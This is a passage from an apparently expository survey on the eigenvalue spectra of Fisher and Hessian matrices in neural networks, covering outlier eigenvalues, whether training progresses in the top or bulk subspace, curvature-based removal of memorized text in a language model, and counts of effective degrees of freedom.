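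Training on labels can add a second group of eigenvalues. If it gathers each class's activations around that class's own average, the C averages differ from m along C − 1 directions, which gives E[hhᵀ] another C − 1 fairly large eigenvalues. Each occurs once per output, so the second group contains C(C − 1). Ten classes would produce 10 outliers and a second group of 90. Papyan gives the same counts for the outliers and the mini-bulk, although Papyan's analysis covers softmax and all the layers. The total of 100 also matches the r² of Deng and colleagues for a target of rank ten, and may explain the sharp drop after about 100 eigenvalues in the experiment with nearly uniform inputs.

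An ordinary classifier has one output per label category, so experiments that varied the "number of classes" changed the number of outputs and the number of categories together. The simulation by Deng and colleagues has 16 outputs and a target of rank four. Its upper group has 16 eigenvalues, which happens to equal both the number of outputs and the square of the target's rank, so the group's size fits either explanation.

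### Experiments that change the labels

Singh and colleagues varied the class proportions while keeping ten outputs. If a linear network fits one-hot labels exactly and its inputs have unit variance in all directions, their theory gives s_i = α_i^(1/L), where α_i is the share of examples in class i. The largest eigenvalue is then L·α_max^(1−1/L). With four layers, it is 0.71 for ten equal classes and 2.4 when one class makes up half the data.

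They tested this on subsets of 5,000 images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using four-layer networks with hidden layers of 64 units. On whitened images, the largest eigenvalue rose with the share of the largest class. This also happened with a standard random initialization, and the results were similar with tanh units. On raw images, the relationship did not hold. Changing the mixture of classes also changes the mixture of images, which alters the input variances unless the images are whitened. The labels therefore affect the largest eigenvalue when the inputs are controlled, but differences in the inputs can easily obscure this effect.

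Singh and colleagues also conclude that such a network has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, the square of its smallest layer width. Their count leaves out the pairs in which one singular value is zero. On whitened CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 input coordinates, the upper group has 100 eigenvalues and the lower group has 30,620. With equal classes, each eigenvalue in the lower group is a quarter as large as those in the upper group, which is far from negligible.

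Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, replaced 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random wrong ones and trained a 20-layer residual network until it fitted every label. They then computed each layer's Fisher block exactly and kept only the part of the layer's weights along that block's top eigenvectors.

The result depended on the images used to compute F. In a late convolutional layer, the top eigenvectors from correctly labelled images preserved the network's accuracy on the real task better than its memorization of the wrong labels. Eigenvectors from a sample of the whole training set separated the two less well. When Bernstein and colleagues combined the blocks of all layers, F from the correctly labelled images separated the two clearly, but F from the sample of the whole training set did not.

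The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the trained network responds to the mislabelled images. Random labels can therefore change which directions are sensitive, but the experiment does not measure how they change the number or size of the outliers.

None of these experiments measures the spectrum of a network trained on completely random labels. By the last-layer argument, the C outliers should still appear, because they depend only on the outputs and a non-zero average activation. The second group should appear only if a network that memorizes random labels also clusters images with the same label.

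### How far the accounts are compatible

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from treating the spectrum as one thing to explain. In the linear network solved by hand, each account is right about a different part of it. The table gives approximate results for changing one property at a time, with the usual starting variances for the weights:

| Version of the network | Largest eigenvalue | Next 1,000 eigenvalues | Zero eigenvalues |
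| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 103 | 1 to 5 | 1,001,000 |
| Hidden biases set to zero | 5 | 1 to 5 | 1,001,000 |
| Input variances evenly spaced on a log scale from 1 to 10⁻⁹ | 102 | fall by about nine orders of magnitude | 1,001,000 |
| 10,000 hidden units instead of 1,000 | 1,000 | 6 to 18 | 10,019,000 |

The hidden biases create the outlier eigenvalue, and the width sets its size. Redundancy produces the zero eigenvalues. The inputs determine how the next thousand eigenvalues after the outlier decay, but changing the inputs barely affects the outlier or the zeros.

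The experiments suggest a similar division in nonlinear networks. The number of outputs and the width explain the outlier eigenvalues, and depth can widen the gap below them. The inputs set the slope of the tail, at least in artificial data. Some exact zero eigenvalues come from symmetries and others from small samples.

The division is less clear among the very small eigenvalues. In the flat oceans that Lanzillotta and Hofmann describe, most of the redundancy depended on which units responded to which images, so the data and the parameterization jointly caused it. A small eigenvalue can also come from an input direction with little variance or from two nearly duplicate units, and the spectrum alone does not show which.

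### A test in a trained language model

Language models are the hardest case, because their thousands of outputs weaken the width argument and the source of their power-law tail is unknown. The transformer of Meterez and colleagues, with its head of about 8,000 eigenvalues, is a suitable starting point. Four variants, each with one change, would test the accounts:

- **Fewer outputs.** Keep the input text and merge the 8,192 possible target tokens into 4,096 pairs. If the outputs set the size of the head, it should shrink to about 4,000 eigenvalues.
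- **Different data.** Train on artificial text in which all tokens are equally common but the next token is as predictable as before. If token frequencies set the slope of the tail, the exponent should change.
- **Random targets.** Keep the input text and draw each target at random with its usual frequency. If the head remains, it does not depend on the model having learned to use context.
- **More width.** Double the width of the layers and keep the text and vocabulary. If width adds only flat directions, the number of eigenvalues above a fixed fraction of the largest should hardly change.

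For the data test, researchers should compute F for both models on both kinds of text, to separate the effect of the training text from that of the inputs over which F averages. They should also measure the Jacobian product without the softmax factor Q, because the variants will differ in how confident their predictions are. They should keep the optimizer and batch size fixed too, since larger batches changed which layers contained the head's eigenvectors.

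Researchers have to measure redundancy separately, because 1,200 rounds of the Lanczos method cannot distinguish an eigenvalue of zero from one slightly below a millionth of the largest. Some exact zeros are easy to count from the architecture. An attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, multiplies two weight matrices to determine which tokens to use and another two to determine what information to take from them. If each product has an inner dimension of 64, it has up to 64² = 4,096 flat directions. A model with 12 layers of 12 such heads would have up to about 1.2 million of these directions, less than 1% of its dimensions if it has 150 million parameters. To find out how many of the other small eigenvalues are effectively zero, researchers would have to move the parameters along their eigenvectors and check whether the predictions change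 on new text.

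## Whether flat directions affect what a network learns and knows

A step along a flat direction barely changes a network's outputs, but experiments show that flat directions contribute to learning during most of training. Other experiments suggest that language models keep some of their knowledge in directions that are flat on average. The strongest evidence against a role for flat directions came earlier, from *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018). Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer found that soon after training starts, the gradient of the loss lies almost entirely within the Hessian's most sensitive directions, about one for each class. If all learning happened there, a ten-class network with millions of parameters would learn in about ten dimensions.

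### The gradient and the top subspace

Gur-Ari and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. During training, they computed the gradient g and the Hessian H on the whole training set. The ten eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues span the "top subspace", and the directions perpendicular to it form the "bulk". The share of |g|² inside the top subspace started small and soon rose close to one.

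The top subspace also changed little after about the first hundred steps, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing. The top subspace began to lose this stability when it included a tenth direction, which fits the nine outliers that Kühn and Rosenow later found in a ten-class network.

For a wider range of cases, Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the cosine between g and Hg, which takes less computation. It was between 0.86 and 0.99 in all nine cases they list, including networks trained on random labels, on a regression task, or with the Adam optimizer. They estimate that a random vector in the top subspace would give about 0.87. But the cosine is weaker evidence, because it also equals one when the gradient lies along a single flat eigenvector.

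To first order, an update of −ηg changes the loss by −η|g|². If nearly all of |g|² lies in the top subspace, an update that keeps only the part of g in that subspace should reduce the loss almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues raised this as a possibility and noted that it assumes the linear approximation holds.

They illustrated the idea with a two-class linear classifier in which all examples of a class are identical. All but two of its directions are exactly flat, and the gradient always lies in the span of the other two. This classifier has nothing to learn along its flat directions, but a real network has many directions whose eigenvalues are small without being zero.

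### Training with and without the top subspace

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the claim by restricting the updates. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. Once the top subspace held more than 95% of the gradient's length, they continued training in two ways:

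- **Top-only training** kept only the part of each update in the current top subspace. The loss stopped falling and in the long run slowly rose.
- **Bulk-only training** removed that part. The loss fell about as fast as in ordinary training.

A 95% share of the gradient's length is about 90% of |g|². By the first-order argument, top-only training should therefore have kept at least 90% of the progress, but it kept none. The networks still had plenty to learn, since training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer. Top-only training also failed with cross-entropy loss and with two standard image classifiers.

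The gradient's alignment with the top subspace came mainly from the randomness of the batches. When Song and colleagues switched to gradients computed on the whole dataset, the alignment disappeared almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. Smaller batches and artificial noise both strengthened it. Yet networks trained with and without this batch randomness followed nearly the same path through parameter space.

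### A valley with two parameters

A loss with two parameters shows how the gradient can point along a steep direction while progress comes from a shallow one. Song and colleagues use

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²),

which is a valley with steep walls in the x direction and a floor that slopes gently in the y direction. Each update uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random. The two average to L, so they act as two batches of data. The learning rate is 0.0001.

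At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient of L is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length is along x. The loss is 0.175, of which x contributes 0.05 and y contributes 0.125, so moving x to zero would leave most of the loss.

The random batches also prevent x from settling at zero. Each update multiplies x by 0.9 and adds or subtracts 0.01y. If y changes slowly, x ends up fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.023|y|. The average effects of one update on the loss are then:

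| Part of the update | First-order change | Second-order change | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along x | −0.0526y² | +0.0526y² | 0 |
| Along y | −0.0001y² | +0.00000003y² | −0.0001y² |

All of the lasting reduction in the loss comes from movement along y. Each step along x adds new noise, and because the loss curves steeply in that direction, this noise raises the loss by as much as the gradient lowers it. The first-order argument leaves out this effect because it uses only the first column of numbers, where x seems about 500 times as productive as y.

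From a starting point of (0.01, 0.5), training x alone leaves the average loss at about 0.19, training y alone lowers it to about 0.05, and training both brings it towards zero. The example explains why top-only training stalls, but it does not fully explain why bulk-only training did as well as ordinary training.

*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies noisy quadratic losses with many parameters. It proves that if the steep directions are much steeper than the rest, then for a range of learning rates, the steep part of an update raises the expected loss while the shallow part lowers it. For the two-parameter loss at (0.01, 0.5), this range runs from about 0.00008 to 0.4, which includes the learning rate of 0.0001.

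The alignment can also arise without noise. With full-dataset gradients and a large learning rate η, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rises to about 2/η, where gradient descent becomes unstable. The parameters then oscillate between the walls of the valley, so the gradient again points across it. Song and colleagues found that top-only training failed in this case too, while bulk-only training worked.

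### What the sensitive directions do during training

If bulk updates produce the progress, good optimizers should enlarge them. Song and colleagues checked this by calculating an effective learning rate for each subspace, which is the learning rate at which plain gradient descent would move equally far along the gradient there. These are the averages over the first 1,000 steps for the small transformer, with full-dataset gradients:

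| Optimizer | Top subspace | Bulk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.47 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.7 |

Training speed increased with the effective learning rate in the bulk. This is only a correlation, since the optimizers differ in other ways.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *BSFA* by scaling the two parts of each update separately in a two-layer transformer. Changing the size of the top part hardly affected training speed, but making it larger caused spikes in the loss. Tripling the bulk part made training much faster, but tripling both parts made it diverge.

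Zhou and colleagues turned this into a training method that shrinks the top part of each update and enlarges the bulk part. With the top part halved and the bulk part quadrupled, two image classifiers matched in 50 epochs the test accuracy that ordinary training reached in 200. For language models, they estimated the top subspace from the main directions of variation in recent updates, because the parameters oscillate most along steep directions. Models with 72 million and 134 million parameters then trained about twice as fast as with AdamW, a standard optimizer.

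The top subspace still matters for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (Zakarin and Singh, 2025) tested bulk-only training from the first step. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, a fully connected network trained without its top ten directions reached 38.6% to 39.0% test accuracy, compared with 39.7% for ordinary training. At a learning rate of 0.1, removing the top 20 directions lowered accuracy from 40.8% to between 19.9% and 32.5%. In similar runs on MNIST, the largest Hessian eigenvalues kept growing under bulk-only training instead of levelling off, until the steps became too large for the curvature.

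One explanation, argued in *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations*, is that random movement along the steep directions, averaged over time, pushes the parameters towards places where those directions are less steep. Di Carlo and colleagues measured a similar force in experiments on low-loss paths. On this view, updates along the steep directions control the curvature even though they do not lower the loss.

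The original claim is partly right about the very start of training. When Zakarin and Singh switched to top-only training after 30 steps, the loss kept falling until about step 50, and bulk-only training was slower during this phase.

In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, which varied the weights of the top and bulk parts, larger bulk updates gave the lowest training loss, but the highest test accuracies came from settings that gave more weight to the top part. Some settings that favoured the bulk also had competitive test accuracy, so the trade-off is uncertain.

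### Why the bulk is not the same as the flattest directions

None of this shows that the flattest directions contribute to learning, because bulk-only training removes one to twenty directions and leaves many that are still fairly sensitive. In the recurrent network of Huang and colleagues, for example, 46 eigenvalues exceed a hundredth of the largest, so removing the top ten would leave 36 of them.

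Directions that are exactly flat on the training inputs cannot contribute to an ordinary gradient step. The gradient of the training loss is the average of J_nᵀr_n, where r_n is the vector of residuals on input n. If J_nv = 0 on every training input, the gradient's component along v is zero. The same is true of any direction with a zero eigenvalue in a softmax classifier's Fisher matrix. Such a direction may shift all the outputs for an input by the same amount, but the residuals sum to zero, so the shift does not affect the loss. Progress in bulk-only training must therefore come from directions between the most sensitive and the exactly flat.

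*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examines how a trained network's parameters change when its starting parameters change. It defines the "bulk" as the directions along which a change to the starting point survives training almost untouched. Restricting training to this bulk stopped progress, whereas restricting it to about 750 directions that training amplifies, or about 1,000 that it shrinks, did little harm to the final test loss. This is the opposite of the result for a bulk defined differently, but the two are consistent because training mostly leaves the directions in this bulk alone.

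Successful training in a few dimensions does not support the original claim either. Song and colleagues cite a small residual network that other researchers trained on CIFAR-10 within 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. Those researchers chose the dimensions to follow the path of an earlier training run. In the two-parameter valley, choosing dimensions this way would select mainly the shallow direction y, while the top subspace is the steep direction x.

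### Splitting weight matrices by curvature

Whether a trained network uses its flatter directions is a separate question from how it learned. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, addressed it by deleting low-curvature parts of the weights. Their main model was OLMo-2 7B, the open language model whose curvature Kalra and colleagues tracked. They used K-FAC to divide the weight matrices of its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately:

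1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix W, record the vector a of activations entering it and the gradient h of the loss with respect to its output. For the loss, draw the next token from the model's own predictions, as the definition of F requires.
2. Average aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and average hhᵀ to get a matrix G. K-FAC approximates the Fisher block of W by G ⊗ A.
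3. Find the unit eigenvectors u_i of G, with eigenvalues γ_i, and v_j of A, with eigenvalues α_j. Each pair gives a component u_iv_jᵀ, which is a matrix of the same size as W with an approximate Fisher eigenvalue of γ_iα_j.
4. Write W as the sum of C_ij u_iv_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j.

Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by γ_iα_j, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest by setting their C_ij to zero. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

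Before editing anything, they checked whether the model uses different components for memorized text than for other text. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens, correctly predicted each of the next 48. At layer 22, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23.1% stronger on memorized text than on non-memorized text. Activations along the most sensitive tenth were 26% stronger on non-memorized text.

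A vision transformer with 86 million parameters showed a larger difference. Merullo and colleagues trained it on ImageNet photographs and gave a tenth of them random labels, which the model could learn only by memorizing. In its last layer, the most sensitive tenth of directions responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorized ones.

### What deleting the flatter components removes

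The edit nearly eliminated exact recitation. The table compares it with two alternatives. One drops the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, without using curvature. The other, BalancedSubnet, uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Measure | Original | K-FAC edit | Singular values | BalancedSubnet |
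| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact recitation of training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Exact recitation of historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

The quotations are the harder test because nobody used them to tune the edits. BalancedSubnet removed much less of this text, so it seems to have learned mainly to suppress passages like those in its examples. Computing the K-FAC edit's components requires no such examples, but Merullo and colleagues used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

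Dropping singular values worked almost as well in this model, so the result does not depend on measuring curvature. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter version, where it cut exact recitation of quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% from dropping singular values.

After the K-FAC edit, the vision transformer gave the memorized wrong label to 3.5% of mislabelled training images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, almost halfway to the 77.2% of a model trained without wrong labels. These results agree with the separation that Bernstein and colleagues found using correctly labelled images.

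The language model's other abilities declined by very different amounts:

| Task | Original | Edited | Share retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
| Trivia questions with an article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
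| PopQA, factual questions from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

The trivia questions give the best comparison because the two versions differ only in whether the model is given an article containing the answer. Accuracy fell by 4 points with the article and 13 without it. It fell most on less common facts. On questions about which person runs a company, accuracy fell by 78% of its original value, while on questions about a country's largest city it hardly changed.

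The edit impaired arithmetic in a narrow way. In one GSM8K answer, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy at counting objects also fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. According to Merullo and colleagues, the model may have memorized sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that uses directions few other tasks need. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

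Logical reasoning mostly survived. Merullo and colleagues report that scores on the selected benchmarks were 95% to 106% of the originals. Their full results include exceptions, such as a drop from 70.8% to 62.4% in accuracy at deciding whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point. This task may also depend on counting, however.

The deleted components were flat only relative to those that remained. Together they held up to 40% of the total K-FAC curvature in the edited matrices, and deleting them raised perplexity by a fifth. This is why the edit did much more damage than the random steps tested by Maddox and colleagues, which had little effect.

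### Flat on average, sharp for a few examples

Earlier studies linked memorized examples to high curvature, which seems to conflict with finding them in low-curvature components. But those studies measured curvature on one example at a time, whereas F is an average over many examples.

Suppose F is an average over 10,000 passages. A direction v affects only one passage, with a curvature of 1,000, and a direction w affects every passage, with a curvature of 1. The Fisher eigenvalue is 0.1 for v and 1 for w. In the quadratic approximation, a step of length 0.1 has these effects:

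| Direction | Fisher eigenvalue | Average divergence | Divergence on the one passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| w | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The step along v ruins the prediction on one passage, but its average effect is a tenth of that of the step along w. An edit that deletes the flattest directions first would therefore delete v before w. Averaging dilutes the curvature that a rare example contributes to F. Merullo and colleagues write that such individual directions "largely cancel" in the average, but strictly nothing in F can cancel, because each example contributes a curvature of zero or more.

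K-FAC makes rare directions look flatter than they are. Suppose an activation direction and a gradient direction each have a squared size of 1 on the same one in 10,000 passages and 0 on the rest. The true average of their product is 1/10,000, but K-FAC multiplies their separate averages and gets 1/100,000,000. K-FAC makes no such error for directions that every passage uses equally. Some of the edit's success at finding memorized text may therefore come from the approximation.

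K-FAC also ignores curvature between layers, which was strong in the Hessians that Granziol and Juarev tested. The edit shows that K-FAC ranks components usefully, but it is not evidence that K-FAC's eigenvalues are accurate.

### New inputs and predictive uncertainty

A parameter direction that is flat on the training inputs is not necessarily flat on new ones. For example, some of Huang and colleagues' recurrent networks failed under new conditions. If many parameter settings fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for a new input, the data do not determine the prediction for that input.

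Bayesian methods turn this disagreement into an estimate of uncertainty. For regression with unit noise and a Gaussian prior of variance τ², the posterior variance along v_i is about 1/(1/τ² + Nλ_i), as in the work of Kobialka and colleagues. Let J* be the Jacobian of a single output on the new input. If the network is close to linear in its parameters, the variance of its prediction is

Σ_i (J*v_i)² / (1/τ² + Nλ_i).

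In the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with τ² = 1 and 100 training inputs all equal to (1, 0), the eigenvalues of F are 1 and 0, so the posterior variance is 1/101 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. The standard deviation of the prediction is about 0.1 on the input (1, 0). It is about 1 on (1, 1), because the training data contain no information about w₂.

Flat directions that come from symmetries add nothing to this sum, because J*v is zero for every possible input, so only directions whose flatness depends on the data can contribute. The linear network solved by hand has 1,001,000 directions that are flat on any data. With only 100 training inputs, another 901 are flat, and all of the uncertainty from flat directions comes from these 901.

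A large network has far too many flat directions to list, but an approximation needs only the sensitive ones. It treats the k most sensitive directions as known and all others as equally uncertain. The uncertainty is then proportional to

|J*|² − Σ_{i≤k} (J*v_i)²,

which is the squared length of the part of the gradient that lies outside the top k directions. If k is too small, this counts directions that the data determine well as uncertain, and a spectrum without a gap gives no natural choice of k. The method can also miss an unfamiliar input if its gradient lies mostly within the top k directions.

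Another approach is to draw parameters from the posterior and run the actual network with each draw. This can go wrong because there are so many flat directions. With a million of them and a standard deviation of τ along each, a typical draw lies about 1,000τ from the trained parameters. Moving that far along directions that are flat at the trained parameters may change even the training predictions. The linearized network avoids this problem because its outputs on the training inputs don't change along these directions, however long the step.

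The variance formula also treats rare examples differently from Merullo and colleagues' edit. The formula uses the total curvature over all examples, Nλ_i, while the edit ranks components by their average curvature. In the example with 10,000 passages, the direction v has an average curvature of 0.1 but a total curvature of 1,000. With τ² = 1, the posterior variance along v is about 0.001, so a single passage is enough to determine the parameters precisely in that direction.

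## Ways of counting effective degrees of freedom

One way to count a network's effective parameters is to count the directions in which the data make the posterior variance smaller than the prior variance. Other definitions count different things, and their results can differ by orders of magnitude for the same matrix. For the linear network solved by hand, which has 1,002,001 parameters, the counts range from 1 to 1,001.

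### Rank

The rank of F is its number of non-zero eigenvalues. In regression, a small step dθ changes the outputs on N inputs by J dθ. F has the same rank as J, so its rank is the number of independent ways small steps can change the outputs. In the linear network, small steps can change the thousand slopes and the constant, so the rank is 1,001, or N if there are fewer than 1,001 inputs.

Rank counts all nonzero eigenvalues equally, whether they are 10⁻¹² or 100. This makes rank hard to measure when the spectrum has no gap. In the recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues, about 1,700 of the 4,611 eigenvalues are less than a ten-millionth of the largest. A ten-millionth is roughly the relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding errors at that precision could hide whether these eigenvalues are zero.

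### Directions that the data determine

David MacKay's effective dimensionality replaces the yes-or-no question of rank with a fraction for each direction. In Bayesian linear regression with unit noise, N observations reduce the variance along v_i from the prior's τ² to 1/(1/τ² + Nλ_i), so they remove a fraction

1 − (1/τ²)/(1/τ² + Nλ_i) = λ_i/(λ_i + z), where z = 1/(Nτ²),

of the prior variance. This fraction is close to one if λ_i is far above z, one half if λ_i equals z, and close to zero if λ_i is far below z. Adding up the fractions gives the effective dimensionality,

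N_eff(z) = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + z).

Maddox and colleagues trace the idea to Cleveland's work on splines in 1979 and its Bayesian use to Gull in 1989. MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992.

Maddox and colleagues also prove that if N is smaller than P, the posterior variance equals the prior variance throughout a subspace of P − N dimensions. This follows from the bound on the rank of F, which makes at least P − N of the λ_i zero.

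To illustrate this, they added observations one at a time to a regression on 200 sine and cosine features. The effective dimensionality of the posterior covariance fell linearly until there were about as many observations as parameters, then slowly approached zero. The effective dimensionality of the Hessian rose towards a limit as the data determined more directions.

For a neural network, the same calculation requires a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. The Laplace approximation, described in lecture slides from the University of Toronto, uses the curvature of the log posterior at its peak as the inverse covariance. The data's part of this curvature is N times the Hessian of the average loss. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, and λ_i/(λ_i + z) is negative when λ_i is slightly negative and becomes infinite at λ_i = −z. The Fisher matrix avoids this problem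 because its eigenvalues are never negative.

### A threshold from a bound on test error

Yang and colleagues arrived at a similar count from a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the test error of a network whose parameters one draws at random from a distribution Q. In the form that Yang and colleagues take from McAllester (1999), with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

test error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖Π) + log(N/δ)) / (2(N−1))].

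Here Π is a prior over parameters, chosen without using the training data. A narrow Q keeps the training error low but has a large divergence from the prior. Along flat directions, Q can be as wide as the prior without raising the training error, so these directions add almost nothing to the divergence.

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, restate the calculation for a Gaussian Π of variance τ² and a Gaussian Q centred on the trained parameters. Let s_i be the variance of Q along v_i. In the quadratic approximation, it raises the average training loss by ½λ_is_i, while its share of the divergence is ½[s_i/τ² − 1 − log(s_i/τ²)]. To choose s_i, one drops the square root and minimizes the sum

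½λ_is_i + [s_i/τ² − 1 − log(s_i/τ²)] / (4(N−1)).

The minimum is at 1/s_i = 2(N−1)λ_i + 1/τ², where the direction costs log(1 + 2(N−1)τ²λ_i)/(4(N−1)). Yang and colleagues count the directions for which

|λ_i| ≥ 1/(2(N−1)τ²).

For positive eigenvalues, these are the directions in which Q has at most half the prior's variance. The count is therefore a hard-threshold version of MacKay's, with a threshold about half of MacKay's z. It uses absolute values because Yang and colleagues apply it to the Hessian, which can have negative eigenvalues.

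For a fully connected MNIST network with about 0.8 million parameters, Yang and colleagues counted 2,429 such directions, or 0.3% of the total. They report a bound of 0.32 on the test error, which is informative because guessing among ten digits gives an error of 0.9. Older bounds have a similar form but use the number of parameters instead. Ignoring constants, the parameter count gives √(800,000/60,000), or about 3.7, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1, whereas the count of directions gives √(2,429/60,000), or about 0.2. Yang and colleagues also optimize the bound numerically, using priors that depend on the data distribution.

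Directions below the threshold also contribute to the bound, so the count of 2,429 does not determine it alone. If their eigenvalues fall as exp(−κi), the formula in Chen and colleagues allows a total of 2/κ for these directions. Mao fitted a slope of κ = 0.0004 to an MNIST network of this size, which makes that total 5,000. A direction exactly at the threshold contributes log 2, or about 0.7, and the most sensitive directions contribute several times more.

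The soft and hard counts can also differ greatly when the spectrum has a long tail. Suppose there are 100 million eigenvalues, proportional to 1/i, and the 100,000th equals z. The hard count at z is 100,000, but the soft count is about 100,000 × ln(1,001), or 690,000, because so many directions each contribute a little. Maddox and colleagues estimate the soft count from the leading eigenvalues alone, which is accurate only if the sum of the remaining eigenvalues is small compared with z. In this example, their estimate would miss most of the total.

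### Counts based on the shape of the spectrum

Two other counts need neither a prior nor a threshold. One is the participation ratio, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i². It is the reciprocal of the probability that two directions drawn independently are the same, when direction i is drawn with probability λ_i/Σλ_j.

The other count is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which expresses the total sensitivity in units of the most sensitive direction. Vu (2026), in *Fisher Width*, derives it from the size of a set of parameter steps. The Fisher width of a set T is the average, over standard Gaussian vectors g, of the largest value of g·F^½v for v in T. For a ball of radius r, the best v points along F^½g, so the width is r times the average length of F^½g. The average squared length is the trace of F, and Vu proves that

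√(2/π) · r√(tr F) ≤ Fisher width ≤ r√(tr F).

The ratio tr F/λ_max behaves like a dimension, since it equals P if all P eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is non-zero. Vu calls it the effective Fisher dimension and uses it in a bound on the gap between training and test loss. But the bound contains it only as a product with λ_max, which equals tr F, so two networks with the same trace get the same bound, other things being equal, even if their effective Fisher dimensions are very different.

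For any spectrum,

1 ≤ tr F/λ_max ≤ participation ratio ≤ rank.

The middle inequality holds because Σλ_i² cannot exceed λ_max times Σλ_i. All three counts are equal when the non-zero eigenvalues are equal, and they differ more as the spectrum becomes more uneven.

### How closely the fit follows the labels

Statisticians also define degrees of freedom without using the parameters at all. Suppose each observation y_i has mean μ_i and Gaussian noise of variance σ², and let ŷ_i be the value that a fitting procedure returns for it. The degrees of freedom are

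df = Σ_i Cov(ŷ_i, y_i)/σ² = Σ_i ∂E[ŷ_i]/∂μ_i.

The two forms agree because differentiating the Gaussian density with respect to μ_i multiplies it by (y_i − μ_i)/σ². df measures how much the fitted values change when the observations change. A procedure that always predicts the same number has df = 0, and one that reproduces every observation has df = N.

In linear regression, the fitted values are ŷ = Sy for a fixed matrix S, so df is the trace of S. For ordinary least squares, this trace is the rank of the design matrix. With a squared penalty, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, S has eigenvalues λ_i/(λ_i + z), so df equals MacKay's effective dimensionality.

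For nonlinear networks, one can estimate df by changing the labels and training again. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, adapt a method by Ye to labels of 0 and 1:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen labels and refit the network.
2. Flip a different few, starting again from the original labels, and continue until each label has had its turn.
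3. Repeat the whole process many times.
4. For each observation, regress the fitted value on the label used in each fit, and add up the slopes.

They applied this to networks with one hidden layer and 200 observations whose labels had nothing to do with the inputs. These are the results for ten hidden units and the weakest penalty on the weights:

| Inputs | Parameters | df, binary inputs | df, continuous inputs |
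| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 41 | 3.7 | 39.1 |
| 4 | 61 | 15.1 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 101 | 124.2 | 178.4 |

Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, so any network on them returns at most four different values, and df stays just below four. Four binary inputs have 16 combinations, and df is just below 16. With eight inputs, df exceeds the number of parameters. This cannot happen in ordinary linear regression, but a network can change its hidden features when the labels change, which lets it fit the noise more closely. With two continuous inputs, making the penalty ten times stronger lowered df from 39.1 to 6.6.

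Zhou and Landsittel compared df with an estimate based on cross-validation, the drop in log-likelihood from the training data to held-out data. For the network with 101 parameters and continuous inputs, this gave about 404 effective parameters, twice the number of observations. A few confident wrong predictions can make the held-out log-likelihood very low, so Zhou and Landsittel prefer df when the model may be wrong. However, df takes a lot of computing time. With 20 flips per fit and 100 repetitions, one estimate for 200 observations takes 1,000 training runs.

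A network that would fit any set of training labels exactly has df = N, regardless of its spectrum. For large networks trained without a penalty, df may therefore just equal the size of the dataset.

### The counts for the linear network

The non-zero eigenvalues of the linear network are one of about 103 and a thousand between about 1 and 5. They add up to 2,102, and their squares add up to about 15,600. With unlimited inputs, the counts are as follows:

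| Count | Question it answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | How many numbers can training adjust? | 1,002,001 |
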